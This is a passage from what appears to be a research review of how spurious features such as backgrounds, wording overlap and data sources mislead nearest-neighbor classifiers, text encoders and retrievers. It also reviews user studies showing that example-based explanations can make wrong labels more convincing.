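The largest gain was 6.4 points, and it left BERT far below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT's accuracy over all pairs did not change, so it must have lost about as much on entailed pairs as it gained on the others. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa made a much larger difference than adding the vote, probably because the neighbors come from the network's own embeddings. If those embeddings group sentence pairs by overlap, the vote also depends on overlap.

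### Current text encoders

BERT and RoBERTa are several generations old, and researchers had trained them on the labels in question. A kNN classifier can instead use a general-purpose text encoder, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Recent studies of these encoders compare the effects of shared words and shared meaning, but they do not repeat Rajani and colleagues' experiment or sort a kNN classifier's neighbors by label and shared words, as PathoROB sorts them by tissue and hospital. They therefore do not show how often a current encoder's neighbors share a color word or a "not" with the query but have the wrong label.

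*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It uses groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. For example, one original describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, and in its distractor the boxes are closed. An encoder passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

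If meaning is the class and wording is the confounder, the paraphrase is an SO neighbor of the original (same meaning, different wording) and the distractor is an OS neighbor (different meaning, similar wording). The encoder fails whenever it weights wording more heavily than meaning, as in the neg-same setup from the compression experiments.

Rizwan and colleagues tested two large encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the 12-billion-parameter KaLM. Both were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. On a harder set of 4,752 image captions, they did best when the main object changed and struggled when only an attribute (such as color or size) or a relation (such as inside versus outside) changed. In a kNN classifier, the harm would depend on the label. Missing whether the pizza boxes in a caption are open would not matter to a classifier that sorts captions by topic,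 but it could cause errors in one that checks whether two captions agree.

The same problem can arise when the label is a position in a debate. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) notes that a text on the opposing side may share at least as many words with the query as one on the same side, which can place its embedding too close to the query's.

### Negation and small edits

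Results on negation are mixed. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that general-purpose encoders often treat a sentence and its negation as similar. But *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) finds that an added negation is easier to detect than a swap of who did what to whom, an antonym or a more general word. In its test, the encoder had to place a sentence in one of more than 275 languages closer to its correct English translation than to an altered version of that translation.

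The two findings are compatible because the tests have different requirements. When the query is in another language, both English candidates differ from it in wording by about the same amount, as in the all-diff setup. An encoder can therefore pass if negation affects its embeddings at all, even if shared words affect them far more. To pass Rizwan and colleagues' test, an encoder has to give meaning more weight than wording.

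None of the encoders in *ALEE*, all with fewer than 600 million parameters, was perfect. Longer texts made the task harder. On one of the three collections, performance was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though only one sentence had changed. A kNN classifier that stores whole documents may be less sensitive to a "not" that changes the correct label than one that stores sentences.

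Whether a model reads two texts together or separately also matters. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested search models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair has two queries, one for each document, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both. Random ranking would do this 25% of the time, and most models in an earlier study had done no better. Newer encoders did, but across this benchmark and a second one on exclusions, only models that read the query and document together performed reasonably well. A kNN classifier embeds its stored texts before the query arrives, so its neighbor search can't use such a model.

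A larger encoder isn't always better at separating similar texts. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) compares statements consistent with a formal set of concepts with very similar statements that contradict it. Accuracy was 73.9% for the smallest Qwen3 encoder and 73.6% for one with about 13 times as many parameters. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 38.8%. Training can reduce these failures, since an older encoder, MPNet, improved from 63.6% to 98.5% after training on such comparisons.

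Computer code is an extreme case because changing one character can break a program. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) gives encoders a description of a task, a correct program and several slightly altered copies. At least one altered copy was closer to the description than the correct program in 66.8% of 938 queries with Gemini Embedding 2 and in 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These figures are high partly because each query has several altered copies, any of which can be closer by chance. In individual comparisons, an altered copy was closer 44.3% of the time. The encoders barely distinguished the programs, with a typical difference in similarity of only 0.002.

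### How much search depends on shared words

Search engines that use embeddings, called dense retrievers, are supposed to find relevant texts even when the wording differs. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested how much these retrievers depend on exact matches. They wrote 250 factual questions and varied the names in the documents. Documents scored higher when they used the same form of a name as the question than when they used another, such as "Houshang Seyhoun" for "Seyhun". The difference was statistically significant for the retrievers tested, though the test statistics don't show how many search results would change.

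In a harder test, a short document repeated the name from the question but didn't contain the answer, while a competing document had the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. ReasonIR-8B, the best of the eight retrievers, chose the document with the answer in only 8.0% of cases. The wrong document was also shorter and mentioned the name earlier, both of which Fayyaz and colleagues found to raise a document's score, so word overlap doesn't explain the whole result.

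Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, isolated the effect of wording by editing queries. The task was to find a classical Arabic poem from a description, and a search succeeded if the poem was among the top five results. In 79 queries that quoted the poem, they reworded the quotation but kept its meaning and approximate length. The success rate fell from 100% to 64.6% for BM25, a standard keyword search, and from 86.1% to 67.1% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

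The large encoder thus depended on shared words, but less than keyword search did. A smaller encoder, gte, depended on them slightly more than BM25 did, falling from 78.5% to 40.5%. On a separate set of queries that described poems with little quotation, Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 74.8% and BM25 only 39.2%, so the encoder captured more than wording. The experiment measures how much the encoders use shared words, but whether that use is a mistake depends on the task, since remembered words are legitimate evidence when someone is looking for a particular poem.

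Standard benchmarks may hide some of this dependence. In *PTEB* (2025), language models paraphrased the texts in 20 test datasets before encoders processed them, and average scores fell on 18. Some of the decline may come from paraphrases that slightly changed the meaning, but the results suggest the original tests rewarded shared wording to some extent.

### Examples retrieved for a prompt

Nearest neighbors also serve as examples in prompts for large language models (LLMs). In in-context learning, an LLM uses a few labeled examples in its prompt to label a new input without further training. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the common practice of embedding the new input and choosing the examples with the highest cosine similarity to it. These are the same neighbors that would vote in a kNN classifier. The paper argues that they often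 help the model little, and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) likewise questions whether similarity in words or meaning reflects how useful an example is.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave the same retrieved examples to a kNN classifier and three LLMs. All four performed about equally well at classifying news articles by topic. With 30 examples, the kNN vote was 87% accurate and the LLMs were 88% to 89% accurate. But on SST-2, a collection of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, the kNN vote was 73% accurate and the LLMs were 92% to 94% accurate.

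A kNN classifier with k = 1 was 68% accurate on SST-2, so the nearest review had the opposite sentiment for 32% of the queries. For the news articles, the nearest example had the wrong topic 15% of the time. The encoder, Sentence-BERT, may group reviews by subject or wording more than by sentiment, but Narnoli and Surdeanu didn't examine what the mismatched reviews had in common.

The LLMs evidently did not follow many of these neighbors. Across the datasets, their answers matched the kNN vote most when the retrieved examples were relevant to the query, and Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that otherwise the models rely on what they learned in training. That is easy for movie reviews, because an LLM can recognize a negative review without examples, but it would be harder for labels that a company invented for its own documents. None of these studies tested whether an LLM working with such unfamiliar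 labels would follow ten examples that share a word with the query and have the wrong label.

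## Which data and training conditions make the failure common

The vote is wrong when OS examples, which share the query's confounder value but not its class, outnumber examples of the query's own class among the neighbors. How often this happens depends on how many examples of each kind are in the training set and how heavily the encoder weights the spurious feature.

### A strong pairing with few exceptions

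The pairing of bird and background in Waterbirds is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest. They put 95% of each class on the matching background and 5% on the other. The training set has 4,795 images, and *SAGE* (2026) lists the size of each group:

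| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose the query is again the duck in the meadow, and the classifier searches this training set for neighbors. If images differ only in bird and background, and background affects the distance more, the nearest neighbors are the 56 waterbirds on land, followed by the 3,498 landbirds on land. An unweighted majority vote is right up to k = 111, tied at k = 112 and wrong from k = 113 on. With k = 200, the value Wu and colleagues used, landbirds would win by 144 to 56.

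A small k looks safe by this count, but real images also differ in pose, light and much else, which mixes the two groups. Let r be the number of times more likely a given waterbird on land is to be among the neighbors than a given landbird on land. The two classes then share the votes in the ratio 56r to 3,498 on average, so waterbirds win only if

r > 3,498 / 56 ≈ 62

If the store held as many waterbirds on land as landbirds on land, any r above 1 would be enough. In the actual store, with an encoder that couldn't tell the birds apart (r = 1), only about one neighbor in 63 would be a waterbird, whatever k is.

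A landbird on water needs an r of only about 5.7, because the store has 184 SS and 1,057 OS examples for it. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder from scratch on Waterbirds and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings. The classifier labeled 57.07% of landbirds on water correctly but only 10.90% of waterbirds on land. This is the order expected from the counts, although a linear classifier doesn't vote among neighbors. Encoders trained on ImageNet do better, but a large gap between groups can remain. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a linear classifier using such an encoder labeled 97.3% of landbirds on land correctly but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

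Two other standard datasets have a similar structure. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label is hair color and the confounder is gender. In MNLI, the confounder is whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The table shows the smallest group in each dataset and the largest group of OS examples that would compete with it in a vote. The accuracies, in percent, are for ordinary networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy.

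| Dataset | Smallest group | Largest competing group | Ratio | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land | 3,498 landbirds on land | 62 | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men | 66,874 other men | 48 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| MNLI | 1,521 entailments with a negation | 11,158 contradictions with a negation | 7 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

The ratio alone doesn't determine accuracy, since CelebA has a lower ratio than Waterbirds and a worse result. Accuracy also depends on how clearly the encoder separates the classes. All three networks classified at least 99.9% of their training examples correctly in every group, so they had memorized the exceptions without learning to handle new ones. A kNN classifier with k = 1 would also score perfectly on its own store, because each stored image is its own nearest neighbor.

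*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives a cleaner test by varying how strongly the spurious feature is paired with the label while keeping the network and training method the same. One experiment uses handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own usual color. The other reverses the Waterbirds task, so the background is the label and the bird is the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

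| Training images that follow the pairing | Colored digits | Reversed Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| 80% | 85.1 | |
| 90% | 66.0 | |
| 95% | 40.8 | 77.4 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | |
| 100% | 0.0 | 36.1 |

In the reversed task, where the label named the background, the networks made mistakes because of the bird, so the failure isn't limited to backgrounds. They had still learned to recognize backgrounds, since even the network trained without exceptions got at least 92.7% right in every group when the birds were absent. The digit network trained with a 100% pairing also retained some information about the digits. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 0.0% to 77.3% when the researchers trained a new last layer on digits with random colors.

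A new last layer can give color little weight, but a kNN vote has no such weights to adjust. The average squared difference between two training embeddings along any direction is twice the variance along that direction, so Euclidean distance depends most on the directions with the most variance. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) found that on Waterbirds these directions usually contain spurious features. A linear classifier on all 2,048 numbers of a ResNet-50 embedding had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. With only the 20 directions with the most variance, worst-group accuracy fell to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.7%. A kNN classifier on the same embeddings may well do worse than the linear one, though the paper didn't test this.

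*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) provides more direct evidence on distances. It compares several versions of CLIP and finds that worst-group accuracy is lower where the embeddings of groups in the same class, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, are farther apart.

### Classes merged from different sources

When one class is rare, researchers often collect examples of it from any available source and take the common class from an established collection. The source then becomes a confounder, and some combinations of class and source may be missing. For example, Kauffmann and colleagues' COVID-19 X-ray training set had 272 positive and 168 negative images from GitHub and 2,552 negative images from NIH, but no positive images from NIH.

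Suppose an encoder groups these X-rays only by source. A negative query from GitHub then has only GitHub neighbors, 62% of which are positive, so most votes are wrong. The 2,552 NIH negatives share the query's label but not its source (SO examples), and they are too far away to vote. A positive patient at the NIH hospital would be worse off, because the store holds no positive NIH X-rays (SS examples). No choice of k or voting weights would help that patient unless the GitHub positives were closer than some of the NIH negatives.

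Merging sources also makes the error rate look low. All the false positives in Kauffmann and colleagues' test came from GitHub, but the overall false positive rate was only 14% because most of the negatives came from NIH. With the same mix of sources as the training set, the rate would have been about 2.5%, and adding more NIH images would have lowered it further without making the classifier more accurate on GitHub images.

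Image compression correlates with the label in datasets that combine JPEG photographs with uncompressed AI-generated pictures, as does the source hospital in tissue collections where one hospital supplied most of the malignant cases.

### Repeated sources and random test splits

Many collections contain several images from one patient, slide, camera location or photo session. These images tend to be very similar and often share a label, so a random sample of the images makes a misleading test set.

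Suppose every session produced ten images with the same label, and a random 20% of all images become the test set. Each test image has nine others from its session, and on average 7.2 of them are in the store. If images from the same session are always the closest, three are enough to win a vote with k = 5, and the store will contain at least three 99.97% of the time. An encoder that recognized only sessions would therefore give almost perfect test accuracy, but the neighbors of a query from a new session would have nothing to do with its label.

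This failure differs from the one in Waterbirds because the test contains no OS examples that could expose it. Every image from the query's session has the query's label. The remedy is to split by session, so that each session's images are all in the store or all in the test set.

Some of the studies already discussed took such precautions. When Ramos and colleagues trained classifiers to identify cameras, they let no photographer appear in both the training and test images. Otherwise, a classifier could have recognized a photographer's favorite subjects. Grisi and colleagues excluded patches from the query's own slide. Kauffmann and colleagues split the X-rays by patient, but their classifier still failed on many GitHub negatives. Splitting by patient keeps near-duplicates of training images out of the test set, but both collections still appear in both sets. Neither Ramos's nor Kauffmann's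 team compared its split with a random one, so their results don't show how much accuracy would have risen if photographers or patients had appeared in both sets.

A random split can hide the problem even if no source appears in both the training and test sets, because the wrong feature is paired with the label in both. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a classifier could mislabel every one of them and still be 98.8% accurate on a random sample. Sagawa and colleagues therefore put half of each class on each background in the test set. But they weighted each group by its share of the training set when computing average accuracy, which is why a model could have 97.3% average accuracy and only 60.0% accuracy on its worst group.

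The error is also hard to measure when there are too few exceptions. A random validation set of 1,199 images would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, whereas the actual validation set has 133. With only 14, an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of roughly 26 percentage points.

A test in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) shows how much a random split could conceal. The researchers ran a trained Waterbirds classifier on 1,000 test images, then blanked out either the background or the bird, as far as the model's own segmentation could separate them. The table gives accuracies in percent. Its last column weights the four groups by their shares of the training set, as a random split would.

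| Visible part | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Average on the test images | Average with training shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 97.6 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 98.2 | 84.7 | 96.5 |
| Bird | 88.7 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 84.1 | 88.4 |
| Background | 90.6 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 97.3 | 61.3 | 89.1 |

On a random split, the classifier would have scored slightly higher with the bird hidden than with the background hidden. On the test images, where backgrounds are balanced, hiding the bird lowered its score by 23 points, while hiding the background lowered it by less than one.

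### Cropping, captions and augmentation

The failure also depends on how heavily the encoder weights a spurious feature, and its training task partly determines this. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins match photographs of fish by the people in them because both learn by matching different crops of one image. A person in the center of a picture is likely to appear in both crops, so features of the person are enough to match the crops, and the encoder gains little from also encoding the fish.

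Printed text, faces and other identifying details often help CLIP match an image with its caption, which would explain why it relies on logos and faces. Both explanations are plausible, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not retrain an encoder with different crops or captions to test them.

Ramos and colleagues tested whether image-text encoders retain traces of image processing and cameras because their training barely alters the images. They trained a CLIP-style encoder on a collection of captioned photographs, once with the usual settings and once with random color changes, grayscale conversion and blurring, as in DINOv2's training. They repeated the comparison with an encoder already trained on a much larger collection.

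The alterations weakened the effect of processing on kNN votes and made it much harder for a linear classifier to identify how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. They also weakened camera traces, but to a lesser extent and less consistently, perhaps because blurring and recoloring disturb the traces of software more than those of a lens or sensor.

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that weak augmentation can't be the whole explanation. SigLIP also learns from images and text without heavy augmentation, yet its embeddings contain less information about JPEG compression than those of some similar encoders.

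Augmentation also helps only with the features it changes. In the two-number embedding (αy, βa), training with random recoloring favors a small β if a stands for a color cast. But β can stay large if a stands for a meadow, because most crops of the photograph still contain some of it. This may be why self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive to compression but still matched fish photographs by the people in them.

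### Training method or training data

Kauffmann and colleagues argue more broadly that in unsupervised learning, the Clever Hans effect arises less from the data than from the model and the learning algorithm. Part of their evidence is that different encoders matched the same two truck photographs on different features. Those encoders had trained on different images, but Liu and colleagues later found that CLIP grouped images by text more than DINO did even when both had trained on the same images.

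Changing the defect detector's distance formula also changed how much the new resizing method hurt its performance, even though the stored images stayed the same. When Kauffmann and colleagues raised the pixel differences to the fourth power, the new resizing lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.83, a smaller loss than with squared or absolute differences.

*Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) tests the role of data in self-supervised learning by resampling an encoder's training images to make the groups more even. If imbalance were the main cause, resampling should reliably improve accuracy on the worst group, but it did not. On CelebA, a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy was 77.5% with the original data and between 75.8% and 81.6% with three resampled versions. On colored digits, all three resampled versions did worse (70.1% to 75.4%) than the original (80.7%). These results favor Kauffmann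 and colleagues' view, although resampling also discards or repeats images, which can itself do harm.

The data matter much more once someone adds labels. Darbinyan and colleagues trained the same kind of linear classifier on the same ResNet-50 embeddings, with about the same number of images as before but equal numbers on land and water. Worst-group accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 60.2% for the original pairing. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports a similar gain with a version of CLIP, from 72.27% in the worst group with a standard linear classifier to 85.67% with one trained to counter the imbalance.

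When the same CLIP encoder labeled images by comparing them with class names, it averaged 90.41% but scored only 35.67% in the worst group. The pairing of birds with backgrounds in Waterbirds can't have caused those errors, because this procedure uses no training images from Waterbirds. But CLIP's own training data probably also showed most waterbirds on water, so we can't tell from this result whether the errors came from the method or the data.

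An encoder's pretraining can matter even more. In *Last Layer Re-Training*, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 74.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while one trained from random weights reached 6.9%. Training a new last layer on balanced data raised the randomly initialized network's accuracy only to 53.9%, so its embeddings evidently held much less information about the birds. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, the difference between the two starting points was small (46.9% and 39.8%). Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varied only from 78.8% to 84.3% across the pretrained encoders in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, including SimCLR and CLIP.

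Kauffmann and colleagues' claim therefore agrees more closely with the evidence on which features an unsupervised encoder emphasizes than with the evidence on how often a classifier built on that encoder fails. A kNN classifier depends on both the encoder, which sets the distances between examples, and the labeled data, which supply the neighbors that vote on the label.

Zhou and colleagues show mathematically how a training objective and a pairing can interact. Their objective, maximal coding rate reduction, favors embeddings that are spread out overall but compact within each class. In their simplest model, an encoder uses either a stable feature that always agrees with the label or an environmental feature that disagrees with it in a proportion δ of the training examples. The stable feature achieves the highest possible value of the objective. The environmental feature falls short of it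 by

½ ln(1 + a²δ(1 − δ) / (1 + a))

where a is a constant that depends on the length of the embedding and the precision of the coding. For a = 2, the highest value is 0.144. With 5% exceptions, as in Waterbirds, relying on the environmental feature costs 0.031, about a fifth of that. With 1% exceptions it costs 0.007, and with none it costs nothing, so the objective no longer favors the stable feature at all.

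They also simulated what happens when the pairing reverses. A classifier that used the environmental feature misclassified 1% of examples when δ was 0.01 and 99% when δ was 0.99. The objective was 0.137 in both cases.

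## Why these neighbors still convince readers

A neural network trained on ImageNet predicted "basketball" for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. Stock and Cissé reported the mistake as a case of bias related to skin color. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel looked for an explanation in the training data by finding the ten "basketball" photographs whose last-layer embeddings were closest to the Obama photograph's. These showed seven black and three white players.

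The ten photographs fit several explanations equally well, although they seem to confirm that the network associates black people with basketball. The basketballs were similar in color to the football and also in the air, often near the top of the picture. Many of the players wore white and held their arms much as Obama did. Papernot and McDaniel suspected that the ball had caused the prediction, so they cropped it out of the photograph, and the label changed to "racket". The new neighbors were white tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white and holding one hand in the air.

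Nobody can tell from either set of neighbors which shared property mattered, because the properties occur together. The count of seven out of ten is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of black players in ImageNet's basketball photographs. If that share were one half, ten randomly chosen photographs would include seven or more black players about 17% of the time. Obama's skin color was the same in both versions of the photograph, yet the tennis players in the second set of neighbors were all white. The network may have matched them on the lawn or the pose, or the racket class may contain few black players.

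The best evidence that the ball mattered is that cropping it out of the query changed the label. This evidence is imperfect because the crop also removed some of the scene around the ball. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball had contributed in addition to skin color. Someone who saw only the first ten neighbors could have been equally confident in either explanation.

### Neighbors from the predicted class

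Papernot and McDaniel searched only the predicted class, so they would have found ten basketball photographs regardless of why the classifier assigned that label. Many systems that explain labels with examples also search only the predicted class, so the examples appear to support the label even when it is wrong.

With a kNN classifier, showing only neighbors from the predicted class can also hide votes. In one of the earlier votes on the duck in the meadow, fifteen landbirds outvoted five waterbirds. A display of the five nearest landbirds, all in meadows, would leave out the five waterbirds, even though they were closer to the query than any landbird shown.

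Giang Nguyen, a computer scientist, led three user studies of such displays. In all three, participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and decided whether the label was correct. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 600 bird photographs, half of which the classifier had mislabeled. Sixty people without special knowledge of birds each judged 30 photographs. Of these people, 33 saw the five nearest training images from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one image from each of the five species the classifier ranked as most probable.

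When the classifier was wrong, the first group noticed only 22.28% of the time, compared with 49.31% for the second group. One bird was mislabeled "Caspian tern", and the five Caspian terns shown with it looked very similar. Most people don't know how many other terns look like that. When the classifier was right, the first group did better (90.99% against 79.78%), because seeing several species made the second group doubt correct labels too. Overall accuracy was 54.55% for the first group and 64.58% for the second.

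Everyone in that experiment saw neighbors, so it doesn't show whether neighbors from a single species are worse than none. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) included a group that saw none. About 60 people judged an ordinary network's labels for bird photographs, given only the label and the network's confidence. Another group of about 60 judged the labels of a kNN classifier with k = 20 that used the same encoder and was almost equally accurate. This second group also saw up to five of the neighbors that had voted for the label. Both groups had first looked at six typical photographs of the predicted species.

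The table combines the two bird studies. It shows the percentages of correct and wrong labels that participants accepted. The gap between the percentages measures how well participants could tell correct labels from wrong ones.

| Year | What participants saw | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No neighbors | 89.9 | 58.8 | 31.1 |
| 2022 | Up to five neighbors from the predicted species | 96.3 | 66.8 | 29.5 |
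| 2023 | Five neighbors from the predicted species | 91.0 | 77.7 | 13.3 |
| 2023 | One neighbor from each of five species | 79.8 | 50.7 | 29.1 |

In the 2022 study, people who saw neighbors accepted more correct labels and more wrong ones, by similar amounts. The neighbors seem to have made the labels more convincing without helping people tell which were correct. However, the two groups judged different classifiers on different photographs, which may account for some of the difference. The 2022 and 2023 results aren't comparable, because the 2023 classifier was more accurate and its remaining mistakes were probably harder to spot.

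The *PCNN* paper cites the 2022 study for a higher figure, stating that users accepted 81.5% of wrong labels. That figure appears to be the share of all labels, correct and wrong, that the kNN group accepted.

### When the wrong class looks different

Neighbors from the predicted class can still expose a mistake if they look unlike the query. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes a bee-eater that a network labeled a lorikeet. The three nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong.

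The 2021 study had 320 participants without special training. About half judged ImageNet photographs, and the other half judged dog breeds. A third of the images were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network mislabel them. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence. Some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and others saw heatmaps of the regions that mattered to the network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

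| Images | Confidence only | With three neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.44 | 76.08 |
| Dog breeds | 61.71 | 57.20 |

The neighbors helped people on ImageNet but hurt them on dog breeds because of the adversarial images. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur, people with neighbors reached 82.88%, the best result of any group and better than the 81.14% from automatically accepting every label above a confidence threshold.

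The adversarial dog images often had neighbors from a breed that looked almost identical to the correct one, such as a mountain dog for a Gordon setter. Most people couldn't see the difference and accepted the wrong label. On adversarial ImageNet photographs, where the wrong class usually looked different, people who saw the neighbors did better than any other group, at 75.07%.

Six machine-learning researchers who used the neighbors on ImageNet scored 76.67%, about the same as the other participants. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but understanding how a neighbor search works didn't obviously help them judge its results.

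A shared spurious feature probably makes this kind of checking harder when the two classes already look alike. Two types of cancer or two species of small brown bird have few visible differences, and a shared stain or background removes one of them. The error is easier to spot when the classes look very different. In the 2022 study, a kNN classifier labeled an ibex a parachute because its neighbors also had clouds in a blue sky, but readers can easily tell an ibex from a parachute despite the similar backgrounds.

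Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, provide some evidence that closeness itself persuades people. They showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants didn't know. Each person judged 36 labels, half of them wrong, using three training images from the predicted class. One group saw the nearest neighbors. The other saw images chosen because they resembled an average image of the class in the regions that best identify it. The formula that ranks these images doesn't involve the query.

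The typical images were about 40% further from the query than the nearest neighbors were, but they helped people notice mistakes more. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the correctness of wrong labels at 2.83 on average when they saw the nearest neighbors and 2.49 when they saw typical images. Ratings of correct labels were almost identical, at 4.35 and 4.33. When a badly written digit gets the wrong label, its nearest neighbors in that class are likely to be badly written too, so the label looks reasonable. A clear, typical example makes the mismatch easier to see.

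Ford and Keane varied how close the examples were to the query but not what made them close, and the digits had no backgrounds to match. None of these user studies reports varying a spurious similarity directly. Researchers could do this with the mislabeled duck by showing some people landbirds in meadows (OS neighbors) and others landbirds on water (OO neighbors). Both sets have the same wrong class, so any increase in the acceptance rate with the first set would measure how much the shared meadow persuades people. Without such a comparison, researchers have to infer the effect of a spurious feature on users from studies of similarity in general.

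### Reasons that readers supply

A typical query, such as the duck on the pond, shares both the bird and the water with its neighbors. Because the label names a bird, users naturally conclude that the pictures matched on the bird. The label is usually correct, so experience gives them no reason to doubt this explanation. A user who has seen a hundred such ducks may trust the neighbors more by the time the query is a duck in a meadow.

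When the shared feature is a trace left by the camera or by compression, the user can't see it and may take any visible resemblance to be the reason for the match.

Physicians also supplied reasons for matches in a heartbeat study by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*. The 14 participants, 11 physicians and 3 medical students, saw the electrical trace of a single heartbeat along with its 50 nearest neighbors from a training set of about 81,000. The display showed how many neighbors belonged to each of four classes, one normal and three abnormal, and overlaid selected traces.

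Ten of the 14 participants explained the classifier's output by medical features they noticed in the neighbors. One said that an elevation and a space in the traces made the classifier "think ventricular", one of the abnormal classes. Suresh and colleagues regard this as a strength of the display, since people could reason in terms they knew. But the display didn't show which features the encoder had used to match the traces. The encoder may have used the elevation, or another feature that occurred with it.

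The participants could also miss non-medical explanations. One abnormal class made up only 2.7% of the training data, so a query of that class sometimes had neighbors that didn't resemble it. Participants found such neighbors confusing, but it didn't occur to them that the training set might contain too few suitable examples. They readily understood this once the researchers explained it after the experiment.

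The 2022 bird study tested how seeing where two images match affects people's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers that take the 50 nearest training images, compare them with the query patch by patch, and let the best 20 vote. Some participants saw five of the resulting neighbors with boxes around the five pairs of patches that determined each match, while others saw the same neighbors without boxes. With one classifier, people were 69.72% accurate with the boxes and 65.72% without them. With the other, they were 67.64% and 64.12% accurate.

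The neighbors were the same with and without the boxes, so people evidently hadn't worked out from the pictures alone what the boxes showed. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that some users became more skeptical when a box marked a patch of background, though they didn't test this separately. The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet, where people know most of the classes and need less help.

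Neighbors can even change how people see the query. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people whether photographs were about baseball and whether a classifier would label them as baseball. Most of the photographs that weren't about baseball showed other sports. Each person judged 60 photographs in three blocks of 20 and learned the classifier's answer after each photograph. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four nearest photographs on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, while a control group saw only the photograph being judged.

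The neighbors helped people predict the classifier's answers. In the final block, the group with neighbors predicted 14.3 of 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for the control group. The result is modest, because the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block and anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. People did better when more of the neighbors belonged to the class the classifier chose, so they seem to have treated the neighbors somewhat like votes.

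The same people became worse at recognizing baseball. Their own answers were 98.9% correct in the first block, before they saw any neighbors, then 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. The control group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, accuracy was 56% with neighbors and 99% without. Glasgow and colleagues chose many photographs because their neighbors came from the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. But users also see such neighbors when the search matches on a spurious feature.

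### When neighbors helped people catch mistakes

Two of the studies found that people were better at resisting wrong labels when they saw neighbors than when they saw another kind of explanation. In the heartbeat study, Suresh and colleagues compared their display with one that gave the predicted class and its probability and highlighted the parts of the trace that mattered most to the classifier. Participants agreed with 73% of wrong predictions when they saw the highlights and 48% when they saw the neighbors. They agreed with 64% of correct predictions with the highlights and 70% with the neighbors.

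Seven participants reasoned their way from a correct first impression to the classifier's wrong answer when they saw the highlights. Suresh and colleagues don't report this for the neighbors. In one case, most of a heartbeat's neighbors were normal, but a participant noticed that the abnormal ones resembled it more closely and chose the correct abnormal class. The participant could do this because the display included neighbors from every class, unlike the displays in the bird studies. The experiment was small, with four wrong predictions per person for each display, and it had no condition without an explanation.

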